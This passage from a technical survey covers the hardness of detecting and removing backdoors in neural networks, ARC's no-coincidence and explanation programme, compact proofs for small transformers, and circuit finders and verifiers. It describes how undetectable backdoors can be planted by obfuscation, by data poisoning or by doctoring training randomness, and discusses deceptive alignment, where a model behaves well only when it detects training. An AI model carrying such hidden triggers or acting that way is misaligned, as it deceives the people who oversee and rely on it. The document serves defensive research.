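Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way of rewriting programs so that, when two equally long programs compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on just one of its 2ⁿ inputs, and a defender who receives that input still does at most negligibly better than a coin flip.

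The proof compares three obfuscated circuits. The first computes the original function and has no backdoor. The second computes the same function but handles the trigger as a special case, which the obfuscation hides from the defender. The third gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The defender cannot tell that this answer is wrong, because the original function's answers look random to anyone without its key. A defender who could distinguish the first circuit from the third would therefore have broken one of the two assumptions.

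The defender lacks only computing time. For a circuit with 100 inputs and a million-bit description, the VC dimension is at most a million, and a defender with unlimited time would lose with probability about 10⁻²³. ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits gate by gate, so the impossibility result extends to those of polynomial size.

Nobody can yet use this kind of obfuscation on a realistic network, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes the known constructions as inefficient and far from practical. It is also unknown whether an efficient defence exists for shallow Boolean circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of their size. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so a defence would have to work without relearning the function.

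### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to know whether a network has a backdoor if its answers are safe either way. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and we need 7 + 5. We pick a random number, say 61, and use the program to compute 7 + 61 = 68 and 5 − 61 = 44, then 68 + 44 = 12. Each step uses a randomised input, so all three are correct about 61% of the time. If we repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common result, an error is very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

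The same idea works for a model that should compute an approximately linear function. To find the answer at a suspicious input, we query the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolate. For example, if the model gives 2 at 0.5 and 2.8 at 0.9, the answer at 0.3 should be 1.6, whatever the model returns there. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad queries. With many input variables, we must choose the two points carefully so that each is uniformly distributed over the whole domain.

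Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed an older defence that averages the model's answers at points near the suspicious input. This works only if the defender averages over distances much larger than the attacker's alterations. An attacker who corrupts the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one input defeats the defence without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Sampling random points from the whole domain avoids this problem because the model has to be accurate on most of them.

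Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds of task. For each kind, the correct answers must be close to a particular kind of function, and the theorems assume that inputs are uniformly distributed.

- For linear functions, the defence needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs, n. But errors can grow by a factor of 20n. With 1,000 inputs, the suspect model must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most of them to guarantee an error of at most 1.
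- For polynomials of degree d, the error grows by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. With 1,000 inputs and degree 3, this is about 7 × 10¹¹, before any constant. Without correctly labelled examples, no method that has to recover the exact polynomial can avoid a factor that grows like a power of n proportional to d.
- For "Fourier-heavy" functions, the defence produces a whole clean model. These are functions of yes/no inputs that one can write as a weighted sum of parities with no very small nonzero weights (a parity depends on whether the number of yes values in some group of inputs is odd or even). They include shallow decision trees.

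In the Fourier-heavy case, the defender queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result. This can take less computation than training a new model, because finding the right parities from random examples alone appears to be hard. However, the theorem covers only very accurate models. For functions with 128 input variables and degree 7, the model must be wrong on fewer than about two inputs in a million.

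These guarantees depend on the task, which the attacker does not control. The defender can test the model's accuracy on a small sample and needs no other assumption about the model. The two approaches to defence therefore differ in almost every respect:

| | Flagging a trigger | Removing a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input? | chance | the attacker |
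| What can the defender use? | the complete function and its answers | the model's answers, and in some cases correctly labelled examples |
| What counts as success? | recognising the trigger | an accurate answer on which the attacker has almost no influence |

Removing a backdoor efficiently requires some structure in the task. If the correct answers form a random pattern, the model's answer on one input gives no information about any other, and removing a backdoor takes about as much work as training from scratch. Recognising objects and continuing text are not random, but nobody has shown that such tasks are close to linear functions, low-degree polynomials or Fourier-heavy functions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether common real-world tasks have suitable structure.

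Defenders who flag triggers, or who use the removal methods for linear functions and polynomials, have to wait for the suspicious input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that waiting can help in a related setting, where the attacker searches for misleading inputs but plants nothing. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct an artificial task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attacks that would defeat any fixed model published with the same training budget.

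### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

All the planting results assume a malicious builder, which is realistic for someone who downloads a model from a stranger or pays a company to train one. A proof that the company ran the right procedure on the right data would not rule out a backdoor, because the company could plant the full-access backdoor for cosine units by doctoring only the random numbers used in training. But these theorems do not show that ordinary training ever produces an undetectable backdoor or an obfuscated circuit.

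Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that one common method of planting backdoors cannot hide them in this way. Many attacks on language models poison the training data by adding examples that contain the trigger and the response the attacker wants. The training procedure must then learn the trigger condition from labelled examples. Suppose 5,000 examples are enough to install a backdoor that responds correctly to 98% of inputs with the trigger and 98% of those without. A defender with 5,000 similar examples could run the same procedure and get a program that recognises the trigger equally well. If the condition is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor by poisoning either.

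Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of trigger condition that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success at installing the condition and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the key was random, recovering the condition required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and both success rates stayed at chance. The two rates also rose together for backdoors from earlier research, which used sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

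The proof is short and looks sound, but the defender needs examples labelled as triggers, which an owner who suspects nothing does not have. The result also does not cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or optimise the training inputs, so it is compatible with the earlier theorems on planting hidden behaviour.

The result suggests that ordinary training will not learn a cryptographically hard trigger condition from labelled examples, but it does not cover behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. A function that is easy to learn from examples can also be hard to analyse from the network's weights. For example, the clique network from the circuit proofs has only one input and computes an almost trivial function, yet finding its smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard.

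Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. In that case the voting defence might not help, because the process that relearns the function resembles the one that produced the deceptive behaviour. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify the part of the network that detects signs of training.

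A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a full record of training. The original function's key would be enough to expose the trigger in the obfuscated circuit, and a training record might help in a similar way. But a full record does not guarantee easy analysis, because one-way functions are hard to reverse even when every step of the computation is public. Christiano and colleagues propose studying versions of the game in which the defender also learns how the function was made, and leave open whether this would make an efficient defence possible.

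## Proofs and explanations supplied with the network

Most of the hard problems so far begin with a finished network and no help from its developers. Along with the weights, developers could supply a proof that the network meets some standard, or a record kept during training of how each behaviour arose. Others would then only have to check an explanation, which can be much easier than finding it. Anyone who has the prime factors of a 600-digit number can multiply them in an instant, and checking a proposed circuit for one input takes a single forward pass.

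Complexity theorists call this kind of extra information advice. It can't help in every case unless NP equals coNP, because short, checkable proofs for all safe networks would be certificates for a coNP-complete problem. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, every proof format leaves some safe networks without a short proof, and even an honest and very capable developer could not supply one.

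But this argument doesn't show which networks those are. The two-unit tent network has a very short proof that its output never exceeds 0.6, and trained networks may often have short proofs too.

### Letting the checker ask questions

In an interactive proof, the checker flips coins and questions a prover it doesn't trust. Theorists have known since 1990 that an efficient checker can confirm any coNP claim this way, with a negligible chance of error, whether or not NP equals coNP. But the prover may need exponential time to compute its answers.

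*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) shows that an efficient prover can sometimes convince a checker that a model is about as accurate as the best model in some class. The checker needs random, correctly labelled examples from the distribution on which accuracy matters. For functions that combine only a few parities, the prover also needs labels for inputs it chooses, but the checker doesn't. Checking takes far fewer examples than learning for one class of functions, but almost as many for another. The guarantee covers average accuracy, so it would not rule out a trigger that almost never appears in random examples.

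### Short proofs for small transformers

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove things about it without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of sequences.

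Running a model on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million) proves its exact accuracy, but this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 51 gets about 3.4 times as much as 50. The output hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on the "direct path", through which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head.

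Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and outputs a number, and a theorem showing that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. For any part of the model that the explanation leaves out, the program must assume the values that would lower accuracy the most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
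|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Same, but bound the leftover errors using singular values only | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 34-million-operation proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives guarantees for the rest from these. It takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees.

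Gross and colleagues trace the loss to what they call compounding structureless errors. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise and fit no explanation. Suppose 100 of them each shift a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 1. In the last row of the table, the models are as accurate as before, but a cruder way of bounding the errors removes almost all of the guarantee.

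These proofs also guarantee only average performance. A bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might output anything, and a hidden trigger could be among them. The proofs still apply to trained networks, and they show that understanding a mechanism can greatly reduce the checking required.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that learned to combine elements of a finite group, such as two shuffles of five objects. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy. A new explanation of these networks also gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a vague or mistaken explanation tends to produce a long proof or a weak bound.

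Researchers have had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one sparse code to rebuild the activations of many layers. The error bound for each layer is K times the bound for the previous layer, plus a new error, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. In practice, the recipe gives meaningful bounds for single feed-forward layers but no meaningful bounds for a whole model.

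Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit. In standard crosscoders for a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature strength at a unit. An extra training penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The higher share should make proofs easier, but the bound for the whole model is still too loose to be informative.

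### Coincidences that need a reason

A proof has to allow for errors that all push in the worst direction, even when nothing suggests that they do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for explanations that meet a lower standard. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 3s, but if 11% were, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

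The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, turns this into a conjecture about Boolean circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate is one-to-one, so two different inputs never give the same output. A circuit has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier V that reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

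- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept

When n = 3, the circuit has nine bits, and 64 inputs end in 000. If their outputs behaved like independent random strings, each would end in 000 with probability 1/8, and the probability that none did would be (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002.

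The probability falls extremely fast as n grows, and for n = 20 it is about 1 in 2^1,500,000. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates each, where every gate acts on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, so if the property arose only by chance, we would not expect any of them to have it. Yet some do, such as a circuit that flips every bit, which turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short advice string can identify this structure.

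The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others. Only the middle n bits affect whether an output ends in zeros, so for n = 3 there are 8 cases instead of 64, and the chance of having the property rises to (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Some of these circuits will have the property for no further reason. V must accept them, so it has to accept the observation that the first n bits are unchanged as sufficient advice, even though about two thirds of the circuits that fit this description lack the property. The 99% condition allows these mistakes because random circuits almost never leave n bits unchanged.

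### What a refutation would take

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a circuit that splits its 3n input bits into x, y and z, leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z unless x satisfies the formula. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V also had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

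Under the conjecture as stated, V could accept every circuit built this way, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because random circuits don't look like that. A family of hard instances is therefore not enough to refute the conjecture. A refutation would have to show that any efficient verifier that accepts all the circuits with the property also accepts more than 1% of random circuits, given suitable advice.

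If NP equalled coNP, a verifier could recognise exactly the circuits with the property, and the conjecture would be true (assuming the property is as rare among random circuits as it seems). An unconditional refutation would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP, which is far beyond current methods. A refutation that assumes a cryptographic conjecture seems more realistic. A proof may also be out of reach. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one could never quite rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

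ARC's researchers arrived at this statement after finding simpler versions uninformative. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier can test for that fairly well without any advice by trying a few random inputs.

Another version was about triangles in graphs. Take three groups of 10,000 points and join each pair of points from different groups with probability 1%. The graph has about 3 million lines and about a million triangles. A graph with 100 million triangles would be about 50,000 standard deviations from the average, which is so improbable that chance should not produce even one among all the possible graphs. ARC's researchers proved a no-coincidence principle for this setting. Their verifier runs in time proportional to the number of lines, which is too short to count the triangles directly. A similar result holds for the permanent, a quantity computed from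 a table of numbers, even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. The researchers concluded that these settings were too simple to teach them much about circuits.

The conjecture may also imply a much stronger version of itself. A circuit is deceptive if it lacks the property but some advice makes V accept it. The set of deceptive circuits is in NP, because the advice together with one bad input is a certificate, so one can translate any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks the property exactly when C is deceptive. A stricter verifier can then require advice for both C and f(C). Circuits with the property still pass, but a deceptive circuit passes only if f(C) is also deceptive.

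If a tenth of the deceptive circuits fail this extra test in each round, 44 rounds reduce their share from 1% to below 0.01%. The argument depends on the unproved assumption that some fixed fraction always fails, and the verifier gets drastically slower with each round. The argument can also count against the conjecture, because anyone who accepts the assumption but finds the stronger version implausible has a reason to doubt the original.

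Sceptics object that the conjecture is uncomfortably close to NP = coNP, and that it might hold for highly compressible systems but not for circuits in general. Random logical formulas give this view some support. With enough clauses, these formulas are almost always unsatisfiable, yet the standard kind of proof that a given one is unsatisfiable is usually exponentially long. A simple fact about a circuit-like object can therefore lack a short proof in a natural format. This isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because unsatisfiability is unsurprising when nearly all such formulas have it. The counting argument for n = 20 makes it plausible that circuits with property P have it for a reason, but gives much less support to the claim that these reasons are short and quick to check.

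### From finding a network to explaining it

The conjecture concerns only whether advice exists, but a developer also has to find it. The argument that finding it is feasible goes back to two 2022 posts by Paul Christiano, ARC's founder.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that once someone has defined "explanation" precisely and written a program that checks explanations, finding one is an ordinary search problem. Suppose a behaviour of a model with 175 billion weights has an explanation that can be written in at most 175 billion numbers. An exhaustive search for the explanation would then take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. If training improves the model in small steps, and each step needs only an equally small change to the explanation, one could update both together.

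Christiano himself raises the objection that an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off under rules that fit in about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. He answers that such a pattern matters only if it comes up often when the grid runs, in which case a search that takes no more computation than running the grid should find it. He concludes that finding an explanation may never take much more computation than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible but says he has neither a strong argument for it nor a compelling counterexample.

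His hardest test case, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime involves picking a smaller number a and checking whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. For a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves 8. But 561 passes for every a, even though it is 3 × 11 × 17, because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

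Numbers can therefore pass the Fermat test through two quite different mechanisms. Mathematicians knew the test for centuries before they found efficient ways to tell the two apart in the 1970s. Training might similarly find a network that behaves like the Fermat test without finding a way to tell which mechanism is at work. Christiano worries about a model that predicts good outcomes both when people are safe and when someone has tampered with the cameras. In 2022 he estimated about a 20% chance that different mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out this problem.

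Inferring that training can find an explanation of a network because it found the network is also weak because it compares the sizes of the two searches, and people don't train networks by exhaustive search. Gradient descent works because small changes to the weights measurably change the error, and a half-finished explanation may give no such signal. The prime factors of a 600-digit number take about as many digits to write as the number itself and are easy to check, but can be hard to find. The person who multiplied them together already knows them, and the best argument for keeping a record during training is that it could similarly preserve information that would be hard to recover later.

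### The programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since replaced the question of whether explanations exist with a more measurable goal, which its 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. The principle is that for any architecture, some algorithm can do at least as well as this sampling in the same time by analysing the weights, given an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the weights' length.

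The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs, the algorithm starts by estimating the average output as zero, and the network outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs tried. Extrapolating from those inputs would give an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further information about the network's structure would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Extrapolation would be misleading for a network that behaves well whenever it detects a test, which justifies this odd-looking estimate.

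The hope is that an explanation supplied with the network will help estimate the probability of rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. A further version adds that every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that sees the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor longer and produces an adequate explanation.

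The Alignment Research Center does not require this explanation to be verifiable. For example, training might try many random sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining procedure can record that this happened, but the estimator has to accept the record without verifying it. This is acceptable for a developer who runs both procedures, but it doesn't help the bank in the backdoor example, which bought its network from a company it has reason to suspect.

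Most of the results so far concern random networks. The main method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) computes the means, variances and higher-order correlations of one layer's activations from those of the layer before. By 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* had reported an algorithm of this kind that estimates the average output of random multilayer perceptrons more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms for such networks.

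Trained networks are harder because the method drops higher-order correlations, and training can make those the largest. In 2025 ARC reported only partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights were trained. According to the 2026 overview, ARC wants to watch training and turn each new piece of structure into advice, because possible obfuscation makes analysing the finished weights hopeless in the worst case. However, it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of recording structure as advice. Its plan to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reason is mostly on hold.

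ARC's researchers formulated the no-coincidence conjecture in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly by the time they published it, but the whole programme still depends on the belief behind it. *Returning to ARC*, which Christiano wrote in 2026 when he came back as executive director, describes two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

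## Experiments with circuit finders and verifiers on trained networks

If trained networks were about as hard to analyse as the worst cases in the theorems, we would expect verification time to rise very steeply as networks grow. We would also expect fast circuit-finding programs to miss small circuits, and circuits that pass every test on one set of inputs to often fail on others.

Each of these has happened in some form, but each also has more ordinary explanations. A verifier may be slow because its bounds are crude, a search program may miss a circuit because it is poorly designed, and a circuit may fail on new inputs because the test inputs were unrepresentative. One way to separate these explanations from hardness is to try a better method on the same network, since quick success would show that hardness was not the obstacle.

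### Deleting connections one at a time

The best-known circuit finder is ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. The user chooses a task and supplies pairs of prompts. For example, "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" calls for "Anna", and a corrupted version of the prompt uses other names. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

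1. Take an edge and replace the activation that passes along it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much the model's predictions change, usually by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat with the next edge until none are left to test.

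Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. ACDC would test each edge once, while an exhaustive search would have to consider 2^79,000 subsets of edges. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC rediscovered the circuits for tasks that researchers had analysed by hand, including the task with the names.

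A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that follows the model less closely. The threshold also applies to each deletion separately, so small changes can add up. A thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they would raise it by 9.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that circuit finders such as ACDC in effect solve the quasi-minimal problem rather than the NP-hard minimal one. They think this explains why ACDC's circuits can fail on other inputs and vary a lot with the task and settings.

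Deleting one part at a time can stop too early, as with the earlier sum of 3, 2 and −2. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a network with two yes/no inputs, x and y, and six components. The first component equals y, the second and third equal x, the fourth and fifth are yes when x and y differ, and the sixth is always no. The network outputs yes when an odd number of components are yes. The second and third cancel out, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output always equals y and the first component alone would be enough. But deleting any one of the first five changes the output for some input. A program that tests single deletions can therefore remove only the sixth component, whatever order it uses, and it returns a circuit of five components instead of one.

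Hadad and colleagues use this network to distinguish four kinds of minimality:

| Kind of circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | the first five |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | the second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | the first alone |

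(They present the first five components as an example that is only quasi-minimal, but since each of the five is indispensable, that circuit is locally minimal too.)

Repeating the deletion passes until nothing more can be removed always produces a locally minimal circuit. A single pass guarantees less. Hadad and colleagues prove that it reaches a quasi-minimal circuit, which has an indispensable component, at some point, but later deletions can make that component dispensable. Adolfi and colleagues' description of ACDC, though modest, may therefore be slightly too strong.

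### Whether the failures come from the method

Adolfi and colleagues cite 2024 tests by Shi and colleagues as early evidence that circuits often lack the expected effects on behaviour, and that results vary widely between tasks. Later comparisons suggest that much of the problem comes from the particular search method used.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster alternative to ACDC that uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that this linear estimate can miss important interactions between components. Any method that scores each part by the effect of removing it alone can also miss interactions. In the earlier four-unit network, such a method would give both a and c a score of zero on the input (1, 1), although the output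 depends on having at least one of them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC with a refined version of this method, EAP-IG, using circuits of the same size. On models with more than 160 million weights, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG's poor results therefore didn't show that good circuits of that size were absent or infeasible to find, since ACDC, which also runs in polynomial time, found them. The original ACDC code broke down on some of these models in preliminary tests, so the researchers used another implementation.

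*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) replaces the edge-by-edge search with gradient descent on a mask that determines which edges stay. On four standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, its circuits matched the full model's behavior more closely than those found by earlier methods. The method also ran on CodeLlama-13B, which is over 100 times larger.

These improvements show that the earlier shortfalls were not evidence of hardness, but they don't show that the new circuits are close to the smallest possible. Testing that would require an exact search or a proof that no smaller circuit works, and neither is available for a language model. The experiments also measure accuracy only on samples of prompts, so they don't establish a guarantee over all inputs.

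### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit that really is the mechanism behind a behaviour should not depend much on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which EAP-IG found markedly different circuits when the prompts were paraphrased.

Part of the variation may reflect real differences in how the model works. Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number. For each subtask, he scored every edge in Gemma 2 2B by how much removing it affected performance, then ranked the edges. If two subtasks are counted as using the same circuit when their rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks form about five families, such as sums with equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. With a cut-off of 0.4 there is only one family,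 and as the cut-off approaches 1, every subtask has its own.

The number of circuits for addition therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. The families found at a similarity threshold of 0.6 seem meaningful, because the model's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first or second. But this evidence is correlational, and Sun scores each edge separately, which can miss parts that compensate for each other.

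Anani and colleagues offer a way to remove the unstable parts of a circuit. In their experiments on images, they start with a set of examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and proceed as follows:

1. Delete each example with probability 0.6 and run any circuit finder on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than 95% of the circuits, allowing for sampling error, and rule it out if it is absent from more than 95%.
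4. Abstain on all other components, and leave them out of the circuit too.

To see what this guarantees, suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that photograph anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can affect at most 40% of the runs, and a component that had 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%. If p is the probability of deletion and t is the required share of votes, a component keeps its majority after r edits as long as

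pʳ ≥ 1.5 − t

An edit may add, remove or replace an example. With p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five edits at the same t would require p to be at least 0.89, which would leave only about a ninth of the examples in each run. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits with large datasets.

They state in the theorem that a certified component stays certified after the edits, but the formula seems to support only the weaker claim that it keeps its majority. A component whose support fell from 95% to 55% would no longer meet the 95% requirement if someone repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset.

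On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Still, the results are good evidence that an ordinary heuristic can miss much smaller circuits. They also suggest that computational hardness was not why it missed them, because running the same heuristic repeatedly found them and took only about 2.4 times as long, thanks to stored intermediate results.

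The results for images are harder to interpret. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits using 70% of the channels and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Also, a circuit that correctly classifies an image the full network gets wrong isn't reproducing the network's behavior.

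The certificate concerns only stability. A circuit finder that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would get a certificate for every component. Showing that a circuit agrees with the network on untested inputs requires a verifier.

### How a verifier works

Modern verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation starts from the range of allowed inputs and works out, layer by layer, what range each unit's value can have. Consider the tent network from the start, whose output is

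max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6 for x between 0 and 1. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the output is 1, which isn't good enough. This bound is loose because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x.

We can do better by replacing the second unit with a straight line that never lies above it. For any slope a between 0 and 1, max(0, 2x − 1) is at least a(2x − 1), so the output is at most

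x − a(2x − 1)

With a = 0 or a = 1, this expression has a maximum of 1. With a = ½ it equals ½ for every x, which proves the claim. A verifier can search for good slopes automatically, and the calculation takes about as much work as a few passes through the network.

In larger networks, no choice of lines may be tight enough. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases:

1. Choose a unit that could be on or off, and consider the two cases separately.
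2. Compute new bounds in each case, where that unit is now exactly linear.
3. Discard the cases that the bounds prove safe, and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases remain, when some input violates the property, or when time runs out.

If we had fixed a = 0 in the example, one split would have been enough. When the second unit is off, x is at most ½ and so is the output. When it is on, x is at least ½ and the output is 1 − x, which is also at most ½.

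In the worst case, this checks every on/off pattern of the undecided units. On a given trained network, the running time depends on how many cases the bounds eliminate early.

### Circuits with a guarantee over a region

Hadad and colleagues use a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits that agree with the network throughout a region of inputs. They consider two guarantees:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's output for every input in small boxes around a few given images. The removed components have a fixed value, usually zero.
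- Patching robustness means that the circuit, run on the given images themselves, stays within the tolerance when the removed components take any values that inputs in the boxes can produce.

The method checks input robustness by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then using the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. Wurm's reduction for comparing two copies of a network works in much the same way. The search for a circuit resembles ACDC, except that it removes a neuron or an image filter only when the verifier certifies that the smaller circuit still meets the guarantee.

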